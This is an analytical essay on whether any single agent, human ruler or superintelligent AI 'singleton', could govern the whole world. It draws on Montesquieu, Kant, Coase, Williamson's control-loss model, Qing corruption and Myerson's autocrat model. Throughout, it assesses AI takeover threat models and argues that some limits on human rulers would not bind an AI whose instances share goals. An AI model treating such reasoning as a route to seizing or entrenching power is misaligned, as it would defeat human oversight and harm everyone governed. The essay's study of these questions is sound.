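# Economic and historical arguments that no single agent can govern the whole world

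## What it would mean for one agent to govern the world

Economists, historians and political philosophers have long doubted that a single ruler, state or organisation could govern the whole world. In its simplest form, their argument is that each territory a ruler adds brings benefits (taxes, soldiers, safety from attack) but also takes resources to control, and the resources needed rise with size faster than the benefits. Expansion therefore stops before it covers the Earth, at the point where controlling the next territory would take more than the territory is worth. Critics of AI takeover scenarios, in which an artificial intelligence seizes power from humanity, now use the same argument against the idea that one machine could end up in charge of everything.

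The argument needs two premises: the cost of adding territory must eventually exceed the benefit, and this must happen before the realm covers the world. The older writers argued for the first and mostly took the second for granted. An invented example shows why both are needed. Suppose every province yields its ruler 10 units of revenue a year, but the first costs 1 unit a year to hold, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. Five provinces then cost 15 units in all, or 3 each, while nineteen cost 190, or 10 each. Economists call this rise in cost per unit as an organisation grows diseconomies of scale. A ruler who wants the largest surplus stops at ten provinces, because the eleventh would cost 11 and bring in 10. But if the world has only eight provinces, he takes them all, even though each costs more to hold than the last.

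### The singleton

Most discussion of AI takeover calls the end state a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

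A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts a moral code that enough people follow and enforce on one another. A world state, a single government with final authority over the whole Earth, is one kind of singleton, but it would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. The AI case that matters most here is a unified superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than humans and whose many running instances pursue the same goals.

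Bostrom's second power, control over major features of a domain, falls well short of directing everything in it, and he says a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with goals of their own. A machine singleton might be barely noticeable, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, goes further and says that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate the existing one on coming to power. It would then have nobody to tax or supervise. It therefore matters whether an argument is about an agent's ability to dominate the world (to defeat or prevent any challenge to its supremacy) or to administer it (to direct what happens there from day to day).

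### Size and the state, from Montesquieu to Kant

The argument from size is much older than the term. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that each form of government suits a certain size of territory. A republic has to be small, because in a large one rich men develop separate interests and hope to rise at their country's expense. A monarchy should be of moderate size, because in a very large one nobles living far from the prince could throw off their allegiance and have nothing to fear from "too slow and too distant a government". A large empire needs a despot, who must decide quickly to make up for the distance his orders travel and use fear to keep distant governors from neglecting their duties.

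That governor presents what economists now call the principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting a subordinate (the agent) to serve a superior (the principal) who cannot fully observe him and whose interests differ from his. The problem requires both conditions, because the prince would not need to watch a governor who wanted exactly what he wants, and the governor's own wishes would matter much less if the prince could see and punish every lapse. A prince who cannot see everything can compensate with harsher punishments. If he catches one lapse in ten, he must threaten a punishment ten times as heavy to deter as well as a prince who catches them all. This is one way to understand why Montesquieu linked great distance to harsh rule.

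His argument is about the form of rule that large empires require, not about whether they can exist. He thought Asia had always had them, partly because of its wide plains and partly because of a "servile spirit" in its peoples. The second reason is prejudice and explains nothing, but the empires were real.

David Hume argued in *Of the Balance of Power* that the downfall of an enormous monarchy can never be very distant from its establishment. He expected the army to cause this downfall. As conquest extends the frontier, the nobles attached to the king stay at court, near their pleasures and fortunes, and refuse to serve in garrisons in places like Hungary or Lithuania. The king has to hire foreigners instead, who have no loyalty to him and will join any malcontent who offers pay and plunder.

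Hume's own cases give his argument mixed support. He judged the scattered lands of the Habsburg emperor Charles V likelier to decay from internal defects than to overrun Europe, and by his account their strength was gone in less than a century, which fits his argument well. Rome is a poor fit. He expected a leading power to provoke a coalition against itself, but he admitted that no general coalition ever formed against the Romans, who subdued their neighbours one after another until they ruled the whole known world. Hired soldiers did later install and depose Roman emperors, as his mechanism predicts, but the empire lasted for centuries after its great conquests, which is hard to reconcile with a downfall soon after the founding.

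In *The Social Contract* (1762), in the chapter that Standard Ebooks titles *The People (Continued)*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that every state has a maximum strength, which it loses by growing. He added that distance makes administration harder, just as a weight grows heavier at the end of a longer lever. Taken literally, this comparison implies a limit on a state's size. If the cost of governing each square mile rises in proportion to its distance from the capital, then on flat ground total cost grows with the cube of the state's radius, while revenue grows only with the square. Cost must therefore exceed revenue beyond some radius. That radius depends on how steeply cost rises with distance, and Rousseau had no figure for that.

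Immanuel Kant applied the point to a government of the whole Earth, though he saw merit in the idea. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that reason directs states to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would finally include all peoples. But he thought states refuse in practice what is correct in theory, so the world must make do with a league that averts war. He rejected the fusion of states under one overgrown power because laws lose their impact as a government increases its range, and a soulless despotism, after crushing the germs of goodness, lapses into anarchy (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, 2006).

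Kant suggested that a world state would be too large to govern effectively, a view critics attribute to his limited historical experience. But *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang 2024) argues that his main objection would stand even if a world state were perfectly possible, because such a state would be in greater danger of despotism than an ordinary one. Its affairs would be too remote from people's lives to keep up public debate. Its rulers, with no foreign enemy to fear, would also lose their reason to leave their subjects the freedom on which commerce, and with it enlightenment, depends. Other scholars read the passage differently. Pauline Kleingeld takes Kant to oppose only the creation of a world state by violence, and Arthur Ripstein takes him to be rejecting colonialism. The passage does not show, on any of these three readings, that one power could not come to rule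 the world.

Economists met the same problem on a smaller scale in the firm, where managers give orders, while people outside it trade at market prices. Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why one big firm does not carry on all production if giving orders saves the trouble of bargaining. He answered that as a firm grows, the cost of organising each additional transaction tends to rise until it equals the cost of leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm.

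### Impossible, wasteful or short-lived

The *World Government* article groups objections to a world state by whether they concern its feasibility, desirability or necessity. Objections about desirability and necessity are addressed to people deciding whether to create one. An agent that means to take control by force does not need anyone to agree that the result is desirable or necessary, so only objections about feasibility are relevant to a takeover. But writers who deny that world control is feasible often conflate three conclusions: that no agent can achieve it, that it would be inefficient, and that it would not last.

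The economic argument, as it stands, supports only the claim that governing the whole world would be inefficient. Coase's firm stops growing when the next transaction is cheaper to leave to someone else, but it could keep growing if its owner were willing to lose money. The ruler in the province example can also expand past the most profitable size. He gets his largest surplus, 45 units, from ten provinces. If the world has fifteen, he can govern them all and still have a surplus of 30, because they yield 150 and cost 120. He runs out of money only beyond nineteen provinces, where total cost exceeds total revenue. Expanding past ten provinces is therefore wasteful but sustainable up to nineteen, and an agent that wants security or supremacy more than surplus has good reason to do it.

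A singleton may not even be wasteful. Bostrom accepts that some singletons would pay heavily for extra layers of bureaucracy, but he weighs this against the gains from ending conflicts that separate powers cannot end themselves. His first example is arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. A state that absorbs its last rival can stop paying for defence against rivals. The last province might therefore be worth far more than the one before it. A cost curve based on firms or empires would not show this, because they all had neighbours.

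Waste does matter while rivals remain, because a conqueror who squanders his revenue may lose the war to one who does not. But anyone who concludes from this that he cannot achieve world control has to show that the waste would be large enough to make him lose. An agent with a big enough lead could waste a good deal and still win. Inefficiency could also affect motive, since an AI whose goals were better served by trading with people than by ruling them might choose not to take over. That prediction depends on the AI's goals, so it offers no reassurance about an AI with different ones.

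The claim that world control would not last is a real objection to fears of a takeover, but its force depends on how long control would have to last to do the feared harm. A collapse after eighty years would keep a tyranny from being permanent, but it would not help if humanity had been destroyed in the first year. The claim itself is also open to question. Bostrom points out that in a world of many states, a badly run state may face invasion, lose its people to emigration, or fall behind competitors whose example inspires reform or revolution at home. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Kant, as Fang reads him, similarly observes that a world ruler has no outside competitor to fear. Kant expected such a despotism to decay into anarchy, whereas Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent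 internal challenges. Without outside rivals, any collapse would have to begin within, so anyone who sides with Kant needs to identify an internal cause of decay that such technologies could not remove.

### Human limits and general limits

All the states and firms behind these arguments were run and staffed by people. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must share the familiar faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, lack of imagination and a tendency to micromanage. Some singletons would have them and others might not. A superintelligence might still face the disadvantages of size, but a supposed limit counts against one only if it comes from physics, mathematics or the structure of the task, rather than from human traits such as slow speech, rivalry and death.

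Hume's mechanism fails the test almost completely. It needs nobles who prefer the court to the frontier and soldiers who will fight for whoever pays them, and a ruler whose forces were machines that shared its goals would have neither. Montesquieu's distant governor is a mixed case, because his fear and his wish to be slack are human but his distance is physical. The delay that distance caused in 1748 came mostly from the speed of horses and ships, whereas a radio signal can reach the far side of the Earth in well under a second. Distance would still make governing harder, as in Rousseau's comparison with a lever, but much less so. The principal-agent problem depends on a conflict of interest, which a unified superintelligence by definition does not have among its own instances. Real systems might not fit that definition, and the problem would return if the superintelligence ruled through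 human officials.

Other limits look more general. Friedrich Hayek claimed that no single mind can gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, partly because that knowledge is spread among many people, and a faster mind does not obviously change that. Other limits are arithmetic. Ten units form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so if a controller had to settle relations between every pair, its work would grow much faster than the number of units it governed. But the world has a finite number of people and places, so even a limit that applies to every agent prevents one from governing the world only if it takes effect at a size smaller than the world. This is the second premise of the cost argument, and it still has to hold for a more capable agent, which may be able to grow larger before reaching the limit.

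## Loss of control through layers of command

The economic argument against a single world ruler depends on the cost of control rising with size. Coase's explanation of why one big firm does not carry on all production relies on such a cost, but it does not give the size at which the cost becomes high enough to stop growth.

Besides the rising cost of organising each transaction, Coase gave two other reasons a firm's growth might be limited. The manager may make more mistakes about where to use people and materials, and workers may want higher pay in a large firm because they prefer small ones. He expected costs and mistakes to increase as a firm's activities became more spread out and more varied. He also expected technologies such as the telephone and telegraph to make firms larger by lowering the cost of organising work at a distance, unless they lowered the cost of using the market even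 more.

Only a cost that rises with a firm's size can explain why there are many firms. If some transactions were just cheaper on the market whatever the firm's size, one firm could leave those to the market and run everything else, as Coase pointed out.

### Distorted messages

Williamson (1967) gave economists a specific cause for such a cost in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*: orders and reports lose accuracy at every level of management they pass through. He took the idea from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's studies of what Bartlett called serial reproduction, in which one person studied a passage or drawing and reproduced it, the next person worked from that reproduction, and so on. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few reproductions, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet the participants often believed that they had passed on everything important.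 In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat.

Later experiments produced results similar to Bartlett's. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), which sets out and extends Williamson's model, reports that Roediger and colleagues (2014) found errors becoming more likely as the chain grew longer in virtually every study using Bartlett's technique. But in an organisation, unlike in these experiments, a manager can put an order in writing, and a subordinate who finds it unclear can ask what it means. The experiments therefore support the assumption that relaying a message loses something, but they do not show how much a real organisation loses.

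Williamson's second reason for expecting a loss of control applies even when orders are written down. A chief executive who already works full time cannot learn about the new parts of an expanded organization and still follow the old parts as closely as before. He has to accept less detail about each part, and his instructions to each become less detailed too. This happens even if every subordinate shares his goals, and disloyal subordinates would add to the loss.

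### Williamson's model

In Williamson's model, one chief directs s subordinates, each of whom directs s more. The number s is the span of control. With n levels, the bottom level has s^(n−1) workers, and an order takes n−1 steps to reach them. At each step, subordinates carry out a fraction α of what their superior intends. If a manager carries out 90 per cent of the chief's intentions and the workers carry out 95 per cent of the manager's, the workers carry out 85.5 per cent of the chief's. When α is the same at every step, the workers carry out α^(n−1) of the chief's intentions, and the rest is control loss.

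With a span of 10, a hierarchy needs only ten steps to reach ten billion workers, more than the eight billion people alive. If α is 0.9, about 35 per cent of the ruler's intentions survive those ten steps. At 0.99 the figure is 90 per cent, and at 0.999 it is 99 per cent. With a span of 100, five steps are enough, and 59 per cent survive at an α of 0.9. But a superior with ten times as many subordinates has a tenth of the time for each, so α would probably fall.

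To find the most profitable size, Williamson compared what the workers produce with what the hierarchy costs. Let P be the price of a unit of output, r the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit, and w₀ a production worker's wage. Each level of management earns β times as much as the level below it. Net revenue is then approximately

P(αs)^(n−1) − w₀sⁿ/(s−β) − r(αs)^(n−1)

The first term is sales, the second is the wage bill for all levels and the third is the cost of materials. Adding a level multiplies output by αs but multiplies the wage bill by s. Since α is less than 1, wages grow faster than output, and at some point another level costs more than it brings in. Setting the derivative with respect to n equal to zero gives the best number of levels:

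α^(n−1) = [w₀/(P−r)] × [s/(s−β)] × [ln s / ln(αs)]

The left side is the control that survives to the bottom, so the equation shows how far a firm should let control fall before it stops adding levels. Take a span of 10, a β of 1.5, and a wage equal to one third of what a perfectly controlled worker would produce after materials. If α is 0.9, the right side comes to about 0.41. Control falls to 41 per cent after 8.44 steps, which corresponds to about 275 million workers. If α is 0.8, the best size is only about 5,500 workers. If α is 0.99, it is a number with 93 digits, far more workers than the world could hold. (Real firms have whole numbers of levels, so the choice at 0.8 is really between 1,000 workers and 10,000.)

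With these wages, raising α from 0.8 to about 0.914 increases the best size from that of a medium-sized company to eight billion people, the entire human population. The model gives a limit for any α below 1, but whether that limit is smaller than the world depends on how faithfully each level carries out orders. An AI whose instances passed on instructions almost perfectly would have a much higher limit than a human ruler.

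These figures are extremely sensitive to the model's assumptions and are not estimates of how large an actual firm or state could become. If wages are half of a perfectly controlled worker's product instead of a third, the best size at an α of 0.9 drops from 275 million workers to about 39,000. Nobody has measured α for a whole organisation well enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.92, a difference that greatly changes the best size in the model.

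The best size here is the most profitable one, but a ruler may want something other than profit, such as total output. Output rises with every added level as long as αs is greater than 1, so with a span of 10, α need only exceed 0.1. At an α of 0.9, a hierarchy of eight billion workers would produce as much as 2.8 billion perfectly controlled workers would, and more than any smaller hierarchy could. In the example it would lose money, because its output after materials would cover only about 90 per cent of the wage bill. A conqueror could eliminate that loss by forcing people to work for about 10 per cent less.

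This result relies on the lost share being merely wasted. If some of the eight billion used their freedom to fight the ruler, a larger hierarchy could make him weaker.

### Whether control loss must accumulate

Some economists reject the assumption that control falls with every level. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that whether slacking limits the size of a hierarchy depends on how superiors supervise. If employees know when someone is watching, they can work at those times and slack at others. Supervisors who slack in the same way watch less, so the losses multiply down the hierarchy and can limit its size. If employees cannot tell when someone is watching, they risk being caught whenever they slack, and the number of levels then does not limit the firm's size.

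Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that the result needs "brave additional assumptions" and cite a mathematical refutation by Camacho and White (1981). Their better objection is that effort is only part of control. A worker who never slacks can still do the wrong thing because the order was distorted before it reached him. Unpredictable inspections would do little about this unless the inspectors knew the original order. Calvo and Wellisz therefore weaken the case that slacking limits size, but they don't answer Williamson's argument about messages.

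Marris and Mueller (1980) challenged that argument more directly, with a model in which good monitoring stops errors from building up, so an organisation can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this would require a copy to reflect the original more faithfully than the original does. They are right that no copy can be more faithful than the original, but a later copy can be more faithful than an earlier one if somebody checks it against other copies.

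Suppose an order is a simple yes or no, and one transmission in ten gets it wrong. The chance that ten transmissions in a row are all correct is about 35 per cent. Now suppose each superior sends the order by three independent routes and the subordinate follows the majority. He then errs only 2.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of ten correct steps rises to about 75 per cent. Five routes would raise it to about 92 per cent. The extra messages cost money, and the method fails if all the messengers misread the same ambiguous sentence. It also cannot restore detail that a busy superior left out. But an organisation can raise α by spending more, and a ruler of the whole world would have a great deal to spend.

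Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the superior knows too little to work out what is wrong and correct it. They think this happens even in a completely stable environment with honest, hard-working staff. In their simulation, a superior uses what she knows to give orders and ask for information, and every message contains slight errors. Gaps in her knowledge lead her to ask worse questions, and the worse answers she gets widen the gaps. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently at an unpredictable time. It also collapsed in the other two when they were run for longer.

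This outcome depends heavily on how the quality of the answers is assumed to vary with the quality of the questions. In an earlier version, the relationship was proportional, and control went up and down but never collapsed. The two economists thought this unrealistic and raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, citing experiments in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. Near perfect knowledge, that exponent turns a shortfall of 1 per cent into 1.2 per cent in the next round and 1.44 per cent in the one after.

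The superior receives a little extra information however bad her questions are, and this works against the growth. In the computer program printed with the paper, the extra information amounts to 0.3 per cent a round, so even without new errors, a shortfall of more than about 1.5 per cent grows faster than it can be repaired. The program also limits the error in any one message to 2 per cent. If the extra information came to 5 per cent a round, it would fully restore the superior's knowledge each round, and control would never collapse. The collapse is therefore inevitable only for a superior with very little independent information, and one who can inspect the work herself or hear about it from outsiders may be able to keep control indefinitely.

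The paper's real cases are more persuasive than its simulation, but they support a narrower claim. One is a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone in the 1980s. Work stopped after a few months because the local government failed to provide transport, but the foreign experts were still there two or three years later. One of the economists had worked for the UN's development programme and had often seen how strictly it controlled spending. He thought the budget was probably in perfect order, even though nobody at the top knew that the project was producing nothing. An organisation can lose control of one thing while keeping a firm hold on another. A world ruler could know very little about what farms and factories were doing and keep close control of the weapons.

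### Why information passes through hierarchies

Organisations need levels, even if every level distorts what passes through it, because nobody has time to read everything. Roy Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, studied this problem through a simple task in which clerks add up a long list of numbers and each clerk can add one number per round. Addition represents any work in which people can combine partial results into a whole.

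A single clerk adding one number per round would need eight billion rounds to add up one number for each person on Earth. Eight million clerks could add a thousand numbers each and then combine their subtotals in pairs, which takes 23 more rounds, or 1,023 in all. With unlimited clerks, the job would take about 34 rounds, and doubling the world's population would add just one more. The fastest arrangements are irregular hierarchies in which some clerks report to people several levels above them so that nobody sits idle.

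In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont asked when dividing such work is worthwhile. Reading a colleague's report takes time, but a person who repeatedly handles one type of information gets faster at it. When specialising saves more time than reading reports takes, the efficient arrangement passes information upwards, often in several stages, until one person has combined it all. Neither theory involves a conflict of interest, so even a perfectly loyal staff would have reason to form a hierarchy.

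*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models an organisation that tries to keep down both wages and delays in decisions. Spans of control should then widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy, but if only speed matters, they should be equal at every level. Williamson's use of a single span, s, is therefore a simplification that best fits an organisation that puts speed far ahead of cost.

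Size looks like much less of an obstacle in this work than in Williamson's, because the time needed to combine reports grows so slowly. However, the person at the top receives a summary. A ruler can learn from a total how much grain the world has harvested, but not which village is about to run out. Whether a hierarchy of eight billion people keeps its ruler well enough informed depends on whether his decisions need totals or details.

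### Evidence from large firms

If size had no disadvantages, large firms should have taken over more and more of the economy. In the United States, however, the 200 largest non-financial companies' share of non-financial corporate assets fell from about 57 per cent in 1933 to around 50 per cent in 1962 and around 40 per cent in 1994, according to *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997). Staffan Canbäck, a management researcher, takes such figures as evidence that firms can grow only so large, but the evidence is weak because American competition law blocked some of the mergers that would have created larger firms.

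Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006), in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?*, tested for a limit more directly. They examined 784 records of American manufacturers with annual sales above $500 million, mostly for 1998. They looked for four weaknesses that Williamson had linked to size in his later work: alienated staff, managers cut off from reality, poor incentives and distorted communication. They couldn't observe these directly, so they used substitutes. For example, company age and senior officers' tenure at the firm represented managers' isolation, and the number of hierarchical levels represented distorted communication.

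Larger firms had more of the four weaknesses taken together. A difference of one standard deviation in size went with a difference of 0.92 standard deviations in the weaknesses (the standardised coefficient). The weaknesses had uneven effects on performance. Managers' isolation reduced growth (a coefficient of −0.61), and poor incentives reduced profitability (−0.37). Economies of scale increased profitability (0.48). All three effects were statistically significant.

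The number of levels, the measure closest to Williamson's mechanism, had no statistically significant effect on profitability (coefficient −0.16) or growth (slightly positive). Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, therefore calls the result for distorted communication inconclusive. *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, a shorter account of the same firms by Canbäck, Samouel and Price, lists it as confirmed, but its model combines the four weaknesses into one measure and so does not test the number of levels separately.

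Even the strongest result has other possible explanations. Young firms may grow faster because they have new products or small shares of growing markets, not because their managers are in closer touch with reality. The data also have large gaps, since Canbäck had the number of levels for only 386 firms and the officers' length of service for only 163. The study makes it plausible that size brings disadvantages, but it does not show that layers of command cause them or that they get bad enough to stop growth.

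Separate evidence supports Coase's suggestion that workers want more pay in large organisations. Canbäck and colleagues cite research by F. M. Scherer, who found that job satisfaction was 30 per cent lower, and pay for equivalent jobs more than 15 per cent higher, in workplaces with more than 500 employees. Brown, Hamilton and Medoff (1990) also found that large firms paid 10 to 15 per cent more, but did not conclude that unhappiness at work was the reason.

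When Canbäck did his research, he reported that no American business had more than ten hierarchical levels or more than a million employees. But Walmart reported about 2.1 million employees worldwide in its annual report for the year to January 2025, and Amazon reported about 1.56 million at the end of 2024. If each manager supervised ten people, Walmart's workforce would need seven steps of command. A hierarchy of eight billion people, nearly 4,000 times as large, would need only three more.

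A world government that managed production would differ from Walmart in more than those three steps, because Walmart mostly runs shops and the government would have to run everything else as well. Coase expected costs to rise as a firm's activities became less alike. Canbäck claims that no firm has competed successfully for long in many markets with a diverse range of products, which is too strong, since India's Tata group has made steel, vehicles and software for decades. But Tata's companies are managed separately, so its head office does not have to direct each business from day to day.

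## Officials and generals with interests of their own

An order can reach the bottom of a hierarchy word for word and still not have the effect the ruler wants. A tax collector may know that he should hand over everything he collects, but keep some anyway. Better communication does not solve this part of the principal-agent problem.

An official stays loyal if the chance that the ruler will catch him (p), multiplied by what he would then lose (L), is greater than what he would gain by cheating (G), or pL > G. To keep him loyal, a ruler can watch him more closely (raising p), pay him more or punish him harder (raising L), or put less money and fewer soldiers within his reach (lowering G).

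### What loyalty costs in a larger realm

*Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng 2011), a draft of an article Sng published in 2014, gives the example of an official who can extort $1,000 from a taxpayer with a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If he is caught, he loses only his wage and the stolen money. He earns more on average by staying honest only if 0.2 × (wage + 1,000) is more than 1,000, so his wage has to be above $4,000. In general, if he can extort an amount G and the chance of detection is p, his wage has to be above G(1−p)/p, which rises steeply as detection becomes less likely.

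Suppose the ruler can check 200 officials a year and each official collects $10,000 in tax. With 1,000 officials, the chance of detection is 0.2, and the wage needed to keep each official loyal is $4,000, for a total of $4 million out of $10 million in revenue. If the realm doubles to 2,000 officials and the ruler can still check only 200, the chance falls to 0.1 and the wage rises to $9,000. Wages then take $18 million out of $20 million. Beyond 2,200 officials, they exceed revenue.

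This happens only because the number of checks stays the same. If the ruler doubled his inspectors along with his officials, the wage would stay at $4,000. The argument from size therefore works only if something prevents supervision from growing as fast as the administration. Sng points out that an autocrat does not let his subjects hold officials to account, so he has to supervise every new agency himself, including the one that inspects the others. A large realm is also more varied, which makes it harder to tell theft from a sensible adjustment to local conditions, and news from its distant parts takes longer to arrive.

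Montesquieu expected rulers to make up for distance with fear, but they can punish only so harshly before honest people turn down posts, because rulers sometimes punish the innocent. If an honest official values his post at $5,000 and faces a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful conviction, he will refuse it once the punishment is worse than losing $250,000. In Sng's model, this limit falls as the population grows, because a heavier workload makes the post less attractive. A ruler who wants to keep his honest officials therefore has to become more lenient while corruption is getting worse.

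He may also decide to let the official steal. In Sng's example, he would pay more than $4,000 to prevent a theft of $1,000.

### Low taxes and corrupt officials in Qing China

Sng used this reasoning to explain why the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911, had so little money to spend. The emperor relied on about 1,500 county magistrates to collect the land tax. His court set a total for each county but could not track what each household owed. A magistrate who delivered the total on time could overcharge people and keep the difference.

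Peasants would rebel if taxes and illegal charges together took too much. If they would put up with losing 20 per cent of their income, the emperor could take 15 per cent when officials stole 5, but only 8 when they stole 12. In Sng's model, a large country is hard to supervise, so its officials steal more and its ruler has to tax less, although the peasants pay just as much in total. Economic growth can even make the ruler poorer, because it gives officials more to steal.

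To test this, Sng compared Chinese prefectures in 1820. Those farther from Beijing paid less land tax per head and had fewer counties for their area, even after he allowed for population density. The result for counties held when he left out prefectures more than 2,000 kilometres away. He found no comparable effect of distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, capitals under earlier dynasties, so the Qing probably had not just inherited the pattern.

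Sng also reconstructed the state's revenue. In 1685 it would have been enough to feed and clothe 9.6 per cent of the population, but this share fell to 5.4 per cent by 1753 and 2.3 per cent by 1848. Much of the fall came before the large rebellions that began in 1796.

The results on distance are more convincing evidence than the fall in revenue, which has a simpler explanation. The land tax was a fixed sum of silver per plot, so rising prices and a growing population would have reduced its real value per head even if officials had not become greedier. Sng replies that the emperors could not raise the tax without crushing the poor, who paid most of the illegal charges. But he has only anecdotes to show that corruption was increasing.

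There is stronger evidence that it was extensive. One estimate he cites puts the magistrates' illegal income in the early nineteenth century at 45 million taels of silver a year (a tael was about 37 grams). In the 1840s, the treasury received only about 40 million taels a year in tax silver. If the estimate is even roughly right, the magistrates illegally took about as much silver as the treasury received in taxes.

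Sng and Moriguchi compared China with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, a much smaller country, and found that the Chinese state taxed less and provided fewer local public goods per head. The shoguns' revenue also grew with the population, while China's revenue shrank after 1750. But China and Japan differed in too many other ways for this comparison to show that size was the cause.

The Qing nevertheless ruled more than 400 million people by 1850, and kept the throne for 267 years after they took Beijing. The empire's size seems to have left their government poor and thinly staffed, but it did not make their rule impossible.

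### Governors with friends in London

The loyalty condition also implies that officials will behave worse if they have less to lose. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) tested this on the British Colonial Office, using records of 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. The study leaves out India, Britain's largest possession, because it had its own ministry. Governors served six-year terms, but the minister in charge changed about every three years, so a governor might answer first to a relative or a man from his old school and then to a stranger. Xu compared the same governor's record under the two kinds of minister.

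A governor with a connection to the minister earned 10 per cent more, because ministers gave such men better-paid colonies. He also raised 4 per cent less revenue a year than he did in the same colony without the connection. Xu explains in Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* that this was mainly because he gave the settler elite more tax exemptions. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when a reform limited the minister's freedom to choose governors and introduced an independent board.

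London could not follow a distant governor's daily decisions, so its main check was dismissal, which a governor had less reason to fear when the minister deciding was a friend. Xu compared the same governor in the same post with and without such a friend in office, so differences in ability between governors cannot explain the lost revenue. Some ministers may have approved of the exemptions, in which case the governor was not disobeying anyone. But Xu (2017), a draft of the same paper, also found more reports of social unrest under connected governors and fewer public awards for them, which suggests that they did the job worse. Still, a 4 per cent loss is modest for officials whom London could barely supervise.

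### Able subordinates

A dishonest tax collector takes some of his ruler's money, but a general or chief minister can overthrow him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this danger in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011); viziers were the chief ministers of Muslim rulers. In their model, an able minister is dangerous because he is better at judging which plots against the ruler will succeed. One of the economists later called it a "toy model" in a Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013).

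Suppose that half of all plots would succeed if a minister joined them. Staying loyal is worth 10 to him, joining a successful plot is worth 15, and joining a failed one is worth nothing. If he cannot tell which plots would succeed, joining one is worth 7.5 on average, so he stays loyal. An able minister with the same preferences is a threat because he can tell which plots would succeed and joins only those.

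The ruler could offer the able minister more than 15 to stay loyal, but he can pay only if he is still in power. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak ones, will choose mediocre ministers for their loyalty and accept worse service. In a later paper, they argue that repression makes the problem worse. It makes the ruler less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does, so he puts even more weight on loyalty. They mention Mao's Great Leap Forward as the kind of disaster that better-informed subordinates have no chance to prevent.

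The dilemma is harder to avoid in a large realm. The ruler of a small, quiet country can manage without brilliant generals or command the army himself, but a ruler with several distant frontiers has to give large armies to other people. Some able subordinates stay loyal, however. Agrippa won the most important battles fought for Augustus, the first Roman emperor, and never tried to replace him.

### Why a ruler needs people who can depose him

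Supporters also have to trust the ruler. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a leader who needs captains to win power and defend it against later challengers. He promises them a share of the revenue if he wins. Once he has won, he would rather keep the money, and the captains know this before they agree to fight.

In Myerson's numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year and a challenger appears every five years on average. If his rivals have 30 captains, the leader needs 30 of his own for an even chance of winning, and he has to pay them 75 a year in total. The 15 a year he keeps is worth 100 to him over his expected reign, after discounting for delay and the risk of defeat. Cheating all his captains and keeping the full 90 a year until the next challenger removed him would be worth 360. His promise to pay is therefore not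 credible if the captains can respond only by refusing to fight for him next time.

Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet, learn whether the leader has cheated any of them, and can depose him at once if he has. Cheating then gains him nothing, and he can recruit all 30. An absolute ruler, whose captains cannot tell each other how he has treated them, can recruit nobody once his rivals have more than about 12. Equal sharing works less well than a single leader with such a court because each new captain would have to receive a full share, which keeps the group smaller, at 18 in the example.

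The problem gets worse for a leader who expects few challengers after his victory, because he will need his captains less often. If he promises them that nobody will ever challenge them again, they can infer that he will never need them again. If the captains can only withhold their support in the next battle, he can recruit nobody against rivals with more than about 16 captains. If challengers appeared once every thousand years instead of once every five, Myerson's formula would lower that limit to about two.

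A human world government is still possible under this result, which suggests that the head of such a government would need a court that could remove him. He and the court could together still form a singleton. The result also depends on Myerson's assumption that a ruler can govern without his captains between battles. A ruler who needed soldiers every day to keep order would have a much stronger reason to keep paying them.

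### What rulers did about it

Rulers have long moved officials from post to post to stop them from building a local following. Britain's six-year terms for governors had some of this effect. But an official who will soon leave has little reason to care about a province's future and more reason to take what he can now. He also arrives knowing little about the place and has to rely on people who know it better.

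In Qing China, inspection mainly protected people who could talk to the inspectors. The court reviewed each magistrate every three years and attached 56 officials called censors to the provinces to report wrongdoing. According to Sng, the censors got information from influential local families, so magistrates avoided overcharging those families and took the money from commoners instead. In northern Jiangsu in the 1840s, powerful households paid 2,000 to 3,000 copper coins for each measure of rice they owed in tax, while ordinary households paid 6,000 to 16,000.

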